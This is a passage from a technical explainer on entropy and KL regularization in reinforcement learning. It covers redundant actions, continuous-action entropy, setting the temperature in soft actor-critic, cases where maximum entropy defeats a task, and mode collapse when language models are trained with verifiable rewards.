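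A KL penalty solves the problem if the designer divides the reference probability among the copies. Reference probabilities of 1/3 for curry, 1/3 for soup and 1/30 for each pasta shape restore the original shares exactly. The designer could instead apply the entropy term only to the classes curry, soup and pasta. The program could then use the same pasta shape every time.

If variety among the shapes has some value, though less than variety among the dishes, the designer can weight them separately. Let α apply to the entropy of the class and β to the average entropy within it. The value of a class is then

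W(c) = β ln Σ exp(r(a)/β),

where the sum runs over its members, and the program chooses class c with probability proportional to exp(W(c)/α). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, ten shapes of pasta have a class value of 5.23 and a combined probability of 4.4%, not far above the 3.5% for a single pasta dish. Economists use a two-stage choice of this kind, called nested logit, to put the two buses in one group and the train in another.

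All of these repairs require someone to know which options are duplicates. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor try to learn this from experience. They replace the entropy of the action with the entropy of the next state. If two of three actions lead to the same place, a uniform choice of action goes there two thirds of the time. An agent that maximizes next-state entropy goes there half the time. Where actions have certain results, the surprise of an action becomes

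−ln[π(a|s) + η(s, a)],

where η(s, a) is the total probability of all other actions that lead to the same next state. The effect is to merge those actions into one. To find them, the program trains a model to infer from two successive states which action the agent took. When several actions could explain the same step, the program treats them as redundant. It doesn't need to predict the next state, which is usually harder.

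If results are random, next-state entropy combines the environment's own randomness with a KL divergence that measures how much an action's results differ from those of the policy as a whole. Baram and colleagues omit the first part because unpredictable results are undesirable in an agent meant to control something.

They tested the method in a grid of four rooms, where the agent starts at the bottom right and the only reward is at the top left. The agent can move up, left and down, and its list of actions also contains n copies of "right". With n = 35, an agent that chooses uniformly among the 38 actions moves right 92% of the time and left less than 3%. As n increased, soft actor-critic failed to reach the goal within the 100 steps allowed, while the version that corrected for redundancy still reached it. In simulated robot tasks without added copies, the correction helped substantially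 when reward arrived only after the robot had covered some distance, but made little difference when every step earned reward. This suggests that redundant actions do the most harm when the agent must explore to find a distant reward.

Merging actions that lead to the same next state doesn't remove every duplicate. If a program can put a spoon on either side of a plate, the two placements are different states and count as two outcomes unless the designer groups them. The same problem arises with language models, where two differently worded answers can have the same meaning.

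A different kind of duplicate appears when an agent builds an object in steps. A program that designs molecules may be able to add the same parts in several orders. The maximum-entropy agent gives each order its own share of probability, so a molecule's total probability depends on both its reward and the number of ways to build it. In one example from *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a molecule is over-represented because two paths lead to it. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) notes that objects requiring longer sequences typically have exponentially more paths. Five distinct parts that can be added in any order allow 120 sequences, and ten allow about 3.6 million. With equal rewards, the larger object would be about 30,000 times as likely as the smaller.

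*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) describes a correction that adds α times the logarithm of a *backward transition probability* to the agent's reward at each step. The designer specifies these probabilities so that, for each partly built object, they sum to 1 over the states that could have come immediately before it. The paths to a finished object then share a single weight, so the probability of that object depends only on its reward.

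### Continuous actions

With continuous actions there is no list of options to count. The entropy of a density p is

h = −∫ p(a) ln p(a) da,

and its value depends on the units. A uniform choice of angle over a range of one radian has an entropy of zero. In degrees, the same range is 57.3 units wide and the entropy is 4.05 nats. Changing from radians to degrees adds the same constant at every step, so it affects the best policy only when the agent can change the length of the run.

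A change of coordinates that stretches some parts of the range more than others has a larger effect. Suppose a cart can travel at any speed from 1 to 10 meters per second and all speeds earn the same reward. If the action is the speed, the maximum-entropy policy is uniform over speeds, and half of its choices exceed 5.5 meters per second. The designer could equally well define the action as the number of seconds per meter, from 0.1 to 1. The maximum-entropy policy is then uniform over that range, and only one choice in eleven exceeds 5.5 meters per second. The cart can do the same things in both cases, but slow speeds occupy more of the second scale, just as the film occupied more of the list when it appeared ten times.

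A KL penalty doesn't depend on the coordinates if the designer converts the reference along with the policy. The designer still has to choose a reference, such as one that is uniform over speed, but the choice is explicit and no longer depends on how a programmer happened to define the controls.

Entropy also takes no account of the distance between actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, a uniform choice from the lower half has an entropy of −0.69 nats. So does a uniform choice from the lowest and highest quarters together, although the second agent has two clearly different kinds of action. Wang, Liu and Pan (2025), in *Learning Intractable Multimodal Policies with Reparameterization and Diversity Regularization*, object that entropy pushes a policy toward uniformity without specifically favoring several peaks. They replace it with

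D(s) = E[ln δ(x, y)],

where x and y are two independent draws from the policy in state s and δ is the distance between them. In the example, D is about −1.59 for the two separate quarters and −2.19 for the single half, so the term favors the separated actions. A program can estimate D from pairs of sampled actions, which is convenient for neural networks that can produce actions but can't calculate their probabilities.

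D uses the logarithm of distance because the plain average distance can be misleading. If a policy uses only two tiny intervals, each 0.01 wide, at the ends of the scale, the average distance between two draws is 0.50, compared with 0.33 for a uniform choice over the whole scale. Maximizing average distance would therefore favor a policy that does almost exactly two things. The logarithm penalizes pairs that are very close together, which reverses the ranking, with D at −3.06 for the tiny intervals and −1.50 for the uniform choice. Wang and colleagues use ordinary straight-line distance. The designer also has to choose how to measure distance, since the distance between the same two speeds differs between seconds per meter and meters per second.

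### Across runs, across copies and within one run

A person who tosses a fair coin once to choose between two activities, and then sticks with that choice forever, has an entropy of 0.69 nats across possible lives but no variety within any one life. An entropy term can have the same effect on an agent. In the mixture that Hazan and colleagues construct, the agent picks one of the policies at the start of a run and follows it until the end, so the mixture's coverage of the states may come mostly from differences between runs.

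The distinction is clearest with ten activities and ten steps. Averaged over many runs, the agent in each row of the table spends 10% of its time on each activity. The entropy of that average is ln 10, or 2.303 nats, for all four agents, so it can't distinguish between them.

| How the agent chooses | Entropy of the whole run (nats) | Average number of different activities in a run |
|---|---|---|
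| Draws one activity and repeats it | 2.303 | 1 |
| Makes a new uniform draw at each step | 23.026 | 6.5 |
| Follows a fixed cycle | 0 | 10 |
| Shuffles the ten activities and does each once | 15.104 | 10 |

Independent draws have the highest entropy, but each activity has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of not appearing in ten draws, so on average 6.5 of the ten appear. All ten appear in about one run in 2,756. The fixed cycle has no entropy and never repeats an activity within the ten steps. Shuffling also includes every activity once per run, but the order varies between runs.

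Several copies of an agent can also provide variety by acting side by side. De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents*, study m copies, each exploring its own simulation of the same environment. If dᵢ is the state distribution of copy i and d is the average over copies, then

H(d) = average of H(dᵢ) + average of D(dᵢ‖d).

The first term measures the variety within each copy. The second is the KL divergence of each copy from the group, which is zero if all copies have the same distribution and reaches ln m if no two visit the same state. Identical copies therefore collect data faster but don't broaden the distribution it comes from. Copies that specialize can together visit a much wider range of states, even if each one is quite predictable.

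De Paola and colleagues trained two, four or six copies of an agent to maximize their joint entropy in small grids with 43 states. Together, the copies visited more states than a single agent did in the same number of runs, though each copy's trajectory was nearly deterministic. A separate program then learned to reach chosen goal squares from the recorded data, and it reached far more of them with the specialized copies' data than with data from a single agent or a random policy. *K-Myriad* (2026) also aims for diversity across parallel copies. However, a user who interacts with only one copy gets only that copy's share of the variety.

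A designer who wants variety within a single run needs an objective that measures it within each run. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, distinguish the entropy of average visits, H(E[d_h]), from the average entropy of visits within a run, E[H(d_h)], where d_h is the share of time spent in each state during run h. The second can never exceed the first. For the agent that repeats one activity, the first is 2.303 nats and the second is zero.

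Their main example is an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. An agent with a *memoryless* policy chooses from the current state alone, so when it returns to the middle, it can't tell which room it has already visited. The best it can do is choose at random each time. If both rooms are equally likely, it explores the same room twice in half of its runs, while an agent with memory goes to the other room.

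Memory doesn't help maximize the entropy of average visits. Hazan and colleagues point out that, for any policy with memory, some memoryless policy has the same average visits, namely the one that takes each action in a state as often as the original policy does there on average. But Mutti and colleagues prove that for the entropy within a run, some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal, while a memoryless policy that needs to randomize does worse. Their proof treats the whole history as the state and gives the entropy of the visits as a reward at the end, which makes the task an ordinary reward-maximization problem. Such a problem always has a deterministic solution, so an agent can be as varied as possible within a run without making random choices.

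Policies with memory are hard to optimize because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. They suggest approximations, such as remembering only recent states or keeping a fading count of visits. The amount of memory needed depends on the task. In a three-state version of the two rooms, the agent needed only the last two states to act optimally. In another three-state problem, in which the agent swims along a river, any memory shorter than the full ten-step run would reduce the entropy it could achieve.

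## Setting the strength of the entropy term

The temperature α sets how much reward an agent gives up for entropy. A designer can fix it, adjust it during training to keep the entropy near a target, or lower it on a schedule. If α is too high for the task, the policy that maximizes the objective can fail at the task, and better training will not fix this.

### The price of a nat

For a single decision, compare the softmax policies at two temperatures, α and a higher α′. Let R and H be the expected reward and entropy of the first policy, and R′ and H′ those of the second. Each policy is the best one at its own temperature, so

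R + αH ≥ R′ + αH′ and R′ + α′H′ ≥ R + α′H.

Unless all actions are equally good, the higher temperature gives more entropy, and the two inequalities rearrange to

α ≤ (R − R′)/(H′ − H) ≤ α′.

The fraction in the middle is the reward lost per nat of entropy gained. As α′ approaches α, so does the fraction, so at temperature α one more nat of entropy lowers the reward by α units. The same argument applies to a whole run if R is the expected return and H is the discounted sum of entropies.

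Comparing the softmax with the policy that always takes the best action gives a limit on the total loss. That policy has no entropy and scores r_max, the highest available reward. The softmax scores at least as much, so R + αH ≥ r_max, and

r_max − R ≤ αH ≤ α ln n

for n actions. Over a discounted run the limit is α ln n/(1 − γ), which at γ = 0.99 is a hundred times the limit for one decision.

Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.

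| α | First action | Second action | Third action | Expected reward | Effective number of options | Largest possible loss, α ln 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.003% | 0.973 | 1.79 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 44.0% | 39.8% | 16.2% | 0.798 | 2.78 | 1.099 |
| 10 | 34.5% | 34.2% | 31.3% | 0.653 | 3.00 | 10.986 |

At α = 0.1, the agent mixes the two good actions and almost never takes the bad one, and its expected reward is 0.027 below the maximum. At α = 1, it takes the bad action about one time in six. At α = 0.01, it takes the second action only about once in 22,000 choices, although that action's reward is only 10% lower. Raising α from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers the expected reward by 0.00187 and adds 0.0178 nats of entropy. This is a loss of 0.105 per nat, which lies between the two values of α, as it should.

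A designer can choose the entropy coefficient α from the desired odds between two actions. If their rewards differ by d, the odds in favor of the better action are exp(d/α) to 1, so odds of k to 1 require α = d/ln k. Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. Making the first twice as likely as the second requires α = 0.1/ln 2 ≈ 0.144. The gap between the first and third is ten times as large, so the first is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as the third. The same α applies to every gap, so the designer can't set the odds for each pair separately. If the second action had a reward of 0.5 and the designer still wanted the first to be twice as likely, α would have to be 0.5/ln 2 ≈ 0.721, and the first action would be only four times as likely as the third.

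The loss can come close to its limit when there are many poor actions. Suppose one action has a reward of 1 and 999 others each have a reward of 0.46. At α = 0.1, each poor action is about 221 times less likely than the good one, but together they account for 82% of the probability. The agent loses an average of 0.442 in reward, compared with a limit of 0.691.

### Reward scale and stakes

Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten, so rewards of 10, 9 and 0 at α = 1 give the same policy as rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 at α = 0.1. For this reason, Haarnoja and colleagues leave α out of the formulas in their original SAC paper and scale the rewards instead.

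The 2018 paper "Soft Actor-Critic" tested several reward scales on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With small rewards, the entropy term outweighed the reward, so the policy stayed nearly uniform and failed to exploit the reward. With large rewards, the robot learned quickly at first, but its policy soon became nearly deterministic and explored too little to escape a poor solution. The best scale differed between tasks, and the paper reports that reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning.

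A scale that suits the start of training may not suit the end. Haarnoja and colleagues point out in their later paper that the size of an agent's rewards depends on its policy, which improves as it learns. The right scale also depends on the length of a time step. If a robot chooses 100 actions per second instead of 50 and the reward per second stays the same, each step has half the reward but the same possible entropy, which is like doubling α.

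The entropy term can add at most α ln n to a decision among n actions, but reward has no such limit. For any fixed α, a large enough difference in reward therefore makes the optimal policy almost deterministic. If α = 1 and three actions have rewards of 1,000, 900 and 0, the optimal policy chooses the second with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴. A fixed α produces substantial variety only when the differences in reward are small.

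With continuous actions, entropy has no lower limit, though it has an upper limit if the range is finite. Confining a uniform choice to a fraction f of its range lowers the entropy by ln(1/f), so this added precision reduces the entropy term by α ln(1/f). The reduction is 2.30α for a tenth of the range and 6.91α for a thousandth. With several action dimensions, the reductions add up.

### As the temperature approaches zero

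As α falls toward zero, the agent gives up less reward for entropy, and in the limit it gives up none. For a single decision, the limiting policy chooses evenly among the actions that tie for the best, or in proportion to their reference probabilities if the objective has a KL penalty. In the three-action example, the second action's probability is zero in the limit, and would be even if its reward were 0.999999.

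*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves a corresponding result for sequences of choices with finitely many states and actions. As the temperature goes to zero, the agent's policy approaches whichever highest-return policy has the smallest total KL divergence from the reference. The result requires at least one highest-return policy to have a finite divergence.

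Minimizing the total divergence doesn't always split ties evenly in each state. Suppose an agent with two actions in every state can go to either of two regions for the same return. In the first region both actions are always equally good, and in the second only one action is ever worth taking. The first region therefore allows ln 2 nats more entropy at every later step. Discounted to the first choice at γ = 0.9, this extra entropy totals 9 ln 2 nats, so the odds of choosing the first region are 2⁹, or 512 to 1, however small α becomes. In a three-state experiment by Jhaveri and colleagues, the learned policy likewise put all its probability on one of two optimal actions in one state.

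Jhaveri and colleagues use two temperatures to split ties evenly. The agent computes its soft values at a low temperature σ and chooses actions with a softmax at a higher temperature τ. If σ falls faster than τ, for example as σ = τ², future entropy has less and less influence on the choice. In the two-region example with τ = 0.01 and σ = 0.0001, the probability of choosing the first region falls from 99.8% to 51.6%. They prove that, with finitely many actions and a uniform reference, the resulting policy approaches an even choice among all optimal actions in every state. They don't say how small the temperatures must be to get within a given distance of that limit.

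Errors in the value estimates can decide which of several tied actions the agent takes. If two actions are equally good but a neural network's estimates of them differ by 0.01, a softmax at α = 0.001 picks the one with the higher estimate 22,026 times as often as the other. At α = 0.1, it picks that action 1.1 times as often. To keep several good actions in use, α has to be well above the error in the estimates.

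With a KL penalty, lowering the temperature toward zero can also fail to lead the agent to the best action. In an example from Jhaveri and colleagues, the action is a number between 0 and 1, and only ½ earns a reward. If the reference is uniform, any single number has probability zero, so lowering the temperature never leads the agent to ½.

### Fixed weights, entropy targets and schedules

A fixed α keeps the weight of entropy relative to reward constant. This works when the designer can say how much reward a given amount of variety is worth and wants the agent to use the same weight throughout. Its weakness is that the designer has to know the reward scale.

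Modern versions of SAC usually adjust α automatically. Haarnoja and colleagues derive the method from a different problem, maximizing the expected return while keeping the average entropy at or above a target H̄. The temperature α is the Lagrange multiplier of this constraint, so it equals the return the agent would gain if the designer lowered the target by one nat. It is still the exchange rate between return and entropy, but the designer now chooses the amount of entropy and the program finds α.

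After each batch of experience, the program measures the policy's average entropy H and changes the temperature to

α − λ(H − H̄),

where λ is a small step size. If the entropy is 0.2 nats below the target and λ = 0.01, α rises by 0.002. In the exact derivation, the agent would find the best policy for the current α before each adjustment, and α could differ at each time step. SAC uses a single α and takes one small step on everything at once. Haarnoja and colleagues note that the usual convergence proof assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but they found that the method works in practice.

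Fixing the weight α and fixing the amount of entropy have different effects when the rewards change. In the table, one agent keeps α at 0.208, and the other has an entropy target of 0.693 nats, or two effective options. Both agents have the same policy for the original rewards.

| Rewards | Fixed α = 0.208: expected reward | Effective number of options | Target of 0.693 nats: α | Expected reward | Effective number of options |
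|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.957 | 2.00 | 0.208 | 0.957 | 2.00 |
| 10, 9, 0 | 9.992 | 1.05 | 2.08 | 9.570 | 2.00 |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.980 | 1.12 | 0.495 | 0.785 | 2.00 |

In the second row, the target keeps a change of units from altering the policy. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), which applies SAC to underwater vehicles, gives this as an advantage because the designer no longer has to tune the reward scale. But if the rewards grew because the choice of action mattered more, the second agent would be giving up ten times as much reward for the same variety. In the third row, the second action has become much worse, and the target forces the agent to lose 0.215 to stay as random as before. With a fixed α, it would act less randomly and lose only 0.020.

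The target is an average over states, so an agent can meet it while giving up much less reward than if it had to meet the target in every state. Suppose an agent spends half its time in a state with two equally good actions and half in a state where one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. An average of 0.4 nats reduces expected reward by 0.011 per decision, because the agent can randomize freely in the first state and take the bad action only 2.2% of the time in the second. Requiring 0.4 nats in each state would reduce it by 0.069. Haarnoja and colleagues argue against a uniform requirement for this reason, saying that the policy should explore where the best action is uncertain and be more deterministic where good and bad actions are easy to tell apart. The target applies to the entropy of individual choices, which *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) calls local entropy, and doesn't control the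 total over a run, which also depends on the run's length.

The designer still has to choose the target entropy, which for n discrete actions can be anything between 0 and ln n. *An Entropy Regularization Free Mechanism for Policy-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the entropy of a softmax rises continuously over this range as the temperature rises, so every value in between has a temperature that produces it. But if k actions tie for the best, the entropy never falls below ln k, and a lower target has no effect.

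For continuous actions, the usual target is −1 nat per action dimension, so the underwater-vehicle controller, with 18 dimensions, has a target of −18. When each action runs from −1 to 1, a target of −1 has the same entropy as a uniform choice over 18% of the range. Yu and colleagues chose the fraction first and calculated the target from it. They used a fifth of the range for robot arms, which gives −0.916 nats per dimension, and a tenth for walking robots, which gives −1.609. Stating the fraction also protects against a mistake with units, because a target of −1 would correspond to less than 2% of the range if the actions ran from −10 to 10.

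*Meta-SAC* (2020) objects that this method of tuning α introduces another setting, the target entropy. That is true, but the target entropy is easier to carry over from one task to another because it doesn't depend on the reward scale. Haarnoja and colleagues compared automatic tuning with a fixed α tuned separately for each task, with five runs per method, and found that automatic tuning worked well on all of their simulated benchmarks.

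*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) points out that the target entropy is supposed to be a minimum, but the usual update holds entropy at the target instead of maximizing it above that level. This is expected if the agent maximizes only return, since any entropy above the minimum reduces reward unless actions are equally good. It is a defect only if the designer wants as much entropy as possible. In simulation, the paper's modified version withstood disturbances better than standard SAC but sometimes did worse without them.

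A schedule lowers α, or the target entropy, during training because an agent needs less exploration as it learns (*Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control*, 2022). If α falls to zero, the finished agent can vary its behavior only among actions tied for the highest expected return. This suits a designer who uses entropy only as a training aid and wants the highest return from the finished agent, but not one who wants its behavior to vary.

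Automatic tuning often acts like a schedule as well. Yu and colleagues report that the official SAC code starts with α = 1 and that α usually falls as the policy's entropy approaches the target. The starting value affects what the agent learns. Starting at 0.1 helped SAC on a simulated walking robot and a lunar lander. But on a walking course with obstacles, the lower starting value hurt the version of SAC that leaves entropy out of the value estimates, because that version needed the extra exploration.

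Changing α during training also changes the soft values that the critic is trying to learn. In a task where a robot arm pushes a box, Yu and colleagues found that SAC did much worse than a version that leaves entropy out of its value estimates, even though the task has no early ending that could distort the agent's incentives. Subtracting the running average of the entropy term removed most of the disadvantage, so they conclude that the shifting average was probably the main cause.

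### When the entropy term defeats the task

Some tasks need precise actions, which have low entropy. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that a maximum-entropy agent may avoid such tasks in favor of situations where it can act freely because its actions make little difference.

The simplest example has two actions, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad state. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn +1, and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. A reward maximizer goes to the good state and chooses an action near zero.

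At α = 1, the soft values of the two states are

good: ln(0.2 × e¹ + 1.8 × e⁻²⁰) = −0.609

bad: ln(2 × e⁻¹) = −0.307.

Discounting by γ = 0.99 gives −0.603 for going to the good state and −0.304 for going to the bad one, so the agent prefers the bad state. The penalty of −20 has almost nothing to do with this, because an agent with the ideal softmax policy practically never incurs it. The good state scores low because the agent has to confine itself to a tenth of the range there, which costs ln 10 = 2.303 nats. At α = 1 this outweighs the difference of 2 in reward. The preference reverses at α = 2/ln 10, or about 0.87. (If one also discounts the final reward, the value for the good state is −0.62 and the reversal comes at 0.86.)

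| α | Probability of going to the good state |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.95% |
| 0.5 | 84.3% |
| 1 | 42.6% |
| 2 | 21.6% |

The ideal policy at α = 1 still goes to the good state 42.6% of the time. SAC did worse in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues because its Gaussian policy has a single peak, which settled in the middle of the actions that lead to the bad state. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a policy-gradient method that they ran without an entropy term, learned to go to the good state.

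Counting future entropy causes the failure. With an entropy bonus that ignores future entropy, the agent would compare expected rewards of about +0.99 and −0.99 at the first decision, and at α = 1 it would go to the good state 88% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues generalize the example in a theorem that covers any problem with continuous actions, any state s in it, and any probability distribution over the actions in s. One can insert new states after s so that the maximum-entropy policy in s becomes exactly that distribution, without changing the optimal policy in any other original state.

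1. Between s and each state s′ that can follow it, they insert an intermediate state.
2. In the intermediate state, one interval of actions, of width w₁, leads on to s′. A second interval, of width w₂, ends the run.
3. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the values of the two outcomes, the soft value of the intermediate state is α ln(w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α)). By choosing the widths and the final reward, they can make this equal any number.
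4. They choose these numbers so that the softmax in s is the distribution they want.

With a suitable reward for continuing to s′, the policy that maximizes ordinary return also stays the same. Zhang and colleagues conclude that doing this in every state can make the maximum-entropy agent perform as badly as the worst policy in the original problem, without changing the best attainable return.

The limit on the loss still holds for a finite number of actions. At α = 0.2, it would take about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, equally bad actions in a state to outweigh a reward difference of 10. When actions are continuous, the interval of successful actions can be arbitrarily narrow, so the loss has no general limit. It is therefore possible to construct a problem that defeats the agent for any α, but the theorem doesn't show how common such problems are. A particular problem can still have a safe value of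 α, as the toy example shows.

The control experiments used α = 0.2, at which the agent in the toy example almost always makes the right choice. But a real controller has more action dimensions and may need precision at every step. Confining each action to a tenth of its range lowers the entropy term by 0.92 per step with two controls, 1.84 with four and 3.68 with eight. At γ = 0.99, losing 0.92 at every step adds up to a discounted total of 92 over a long run.

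Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with PPO on three difficult simulated control tasks, with five runs of each method. In the first, a vehicle had to follow a curved path at high speed using steering and throttle. In the second, a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, had to follow a path by setting the speed of each rotor. In the third, a four-legged robot had to walk by controlling eight joints. SAC did worse than PPO on all three, though it learned well on a simplified quadrotor with only two controls. SAC did clearly better than PPO on three other tasks, including Hopper, which uses a one-legged hopping robot.

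SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides their use of entropy, so these comparisons alone don't show that entropy caused the failures. To examine the cause more directly, Zhang and colleagues trained a second critic on the same stored experience but without entropy in its targets. In a state where the vehicle was about to leave the path, this plain critic gave high values only to a small region of actions that would steer the vehicle back. The soft critic gave higher values to actions that took it farther away, because the policy had high entropy in the states that followed. On the quadrotor, the soft critic gave the highest values to actions with too little thrust to stay in the air. In both cases, the stored experience contained enough information to find a good action, but the soft critic rated worse actions higher.

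SAC-AdaEnt, their adaptive version of SAC, samples several actions in each state and measures how similar the two critics' values for them are. If the similarity is below a threshold, the policy update uses the plain values; otherwise it uses the soft ones. Both updates include the entropy of the current choice, so the method in effect switches from the maximum-entropy objective to an entropy bonus in states where future entropy distorts the decision. Zhang and colleagues made the same change to soft Q-learning. Their results are given below as mean return plus or minus one standard deviation (higher is better).

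| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning, adaptive | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

Automatic tuning helped on the vehicle but did worse than a fixed α on the quadrotor and Hopper. It uses one α for all states, so it can't remove the entropy term where precision matters and keep it elsewhere. The adaptive version reduced SAC's average losses by 38% on the vehicle and 48% on the quadrotor, and its average on Hopper was slightly lower. The vehicle results vary so much that the improvement could be partly chance. The quadrotor result is more convincing, since the spread between runs also fell sharply, and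 soft Q-learning improved on both tasks.

Zhang and colleagues don't propose SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because properly comparing the two critics requires values from across the whole range of actions, which is unrealistic when actions have many dimensions. For safety-critical control, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a more conservative target entropy or a separate safety layer added to SAC.

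## Keeping varied answers when training language models

Reinforcement learning tends to make a language model's answers more alike, so designers of these models more often have to deal with too little variety than too much. When a robot needs precise control, an entropy term can be too strong and make the robot's behavior too varied.

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. A complete answer is a trajectory. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks each finished answer and usually gives it a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Most of the experiments below use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus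 that average. GRPO also divides this difference by the spread of rewards in the group.

*Entropy collapse* is a rapid fall in the policy's entropy during training. *Mode collapse* occurs when the policy concentrates on one or a few of several good kinds of answer. They often occur together, but a model can lose entropy just by making fewer mistakes, and it can keep its entropy while using a single method by wording that method in many ways.

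### Token entropy, distinct solutions and pass@k

The most common measure of variety is token entropy, the entropy of the next token averaged over the positions in an answer. Training programs can record it with almost no extra computation, but it doesn't show whether a different token would have led to a different solution. Counting distinct correct solutions is more direct, though someone has to decide when two solutions are the same.

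A third measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves one of them in 20% of attempts and the other in 2%. After training, it solves the easier one in 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the model before training almost certainly solves the easier one and has a 92% chance (1 − 0.98¹²⁸) of solving the harder one. Its average pass@128 is 96%, compared with 50% after training.

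In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better with one attempt in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but their base models, the versions before reinforcement learning, overtook them as the number of attempts, k, increased. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained counterpart. Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in another test, GSM8K. For 24 of the 25 hardest questions that the base model had solved, at least one answer had valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues conclude that training mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already find.

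Pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve but not how many ways it can solve each one, so a model that solves every problem by the same method still gets a perfect score.

### What a KL penalty keeps

Suppose a question has two correct answers. The reference policy gives one of them a probability of 0.09 and the other 0.01, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.90. Training uses a KL penalty with α = 0.1. As derived earlier, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/α).

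| Answer | Reference | Trained, both correct answers earn 1 | Trained, rarer one earns 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct answer | 0.09 | 0.900 | 0.960 |
| Rarer correct answer | 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.039 |
| All wrong answers | 0.90 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Ratio of the correct answers | 9:1 | 9:1 | 24:1 |

A KL penalty doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded options, which here stays at 9:1. The rarer answer becomes ten times as common, but only because the wrong answers have almost disappeared. The effective number of correct answers is 1.38 both before and after training, so the penalty has added no variety. Changing α doesn't help, since it affects only how much probability remains on the wrong answers.

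Even a slight difference in reward changes the ratio. At α = 0.1, lowering the rarer answer's reward from 1 to 0.9 multiplies the ratio by exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7. At α = 0.001, the same difference multiplies it by e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) build their argument on these two properties in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which appeared at ICLR 2026. They describe 0.001 as a commonly used weight and conclude that mode collapse is often the correct solution of the objective, so better optimization can't prevent it. Their project page adds that entropy regularization shares the second property. Juneja and colleagues prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that the probability stays positive. For the rarer answer, with a reward of 0.9 and α = 0.001, that probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

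The formula also shows how to make two answers equally likely. The rarer one needs an extra reward of α ln(0.09/0.01), which is 0.22 at α = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues turn this into a method called *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA):

1. The designer sets a threshold above which an answer counts as good.
2. Among the good answers in a batch, the program picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor.
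3. It gives every good answer the anchor's reward plus α ln(π_ref(anchor)/π_ref(answer)).
4. It leaves the rewards of all other answers unchanged and trains as usual.

In the example, the rarer answer earns 1.22, and each correct answer ends up with a probability of almost exactly 50%. By design, MARA ignores differences in reward above the threshold, so a designer who cares about those differences has to set the threshold high. MARA also equalizes the probabilities of individual texts rather than of meanings, so a solution that can be worded in many ways gets a larger total share, as duplicate options do.

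To test MARA, GX-Chen and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run settled on a single number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. Because the rewards are equal, the optimum under the ordinary penalty keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. The collapse was therefore more severe than the formula predicts, unless the base model almost never chose the other number. The training process itself probably contributed to the collapse.

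The evidence from open-ended questions is weaker. On a test of creative answers, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 3.96 distinct kinds of answer after GRPO, 4.14 after MARA with the usual KL penalty and 4.62 after MARA with the forward version described below. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25. On a separate measure of differences in meaning, MARA showed no improvement over GRPO.

### How training can favor one of two equal answers

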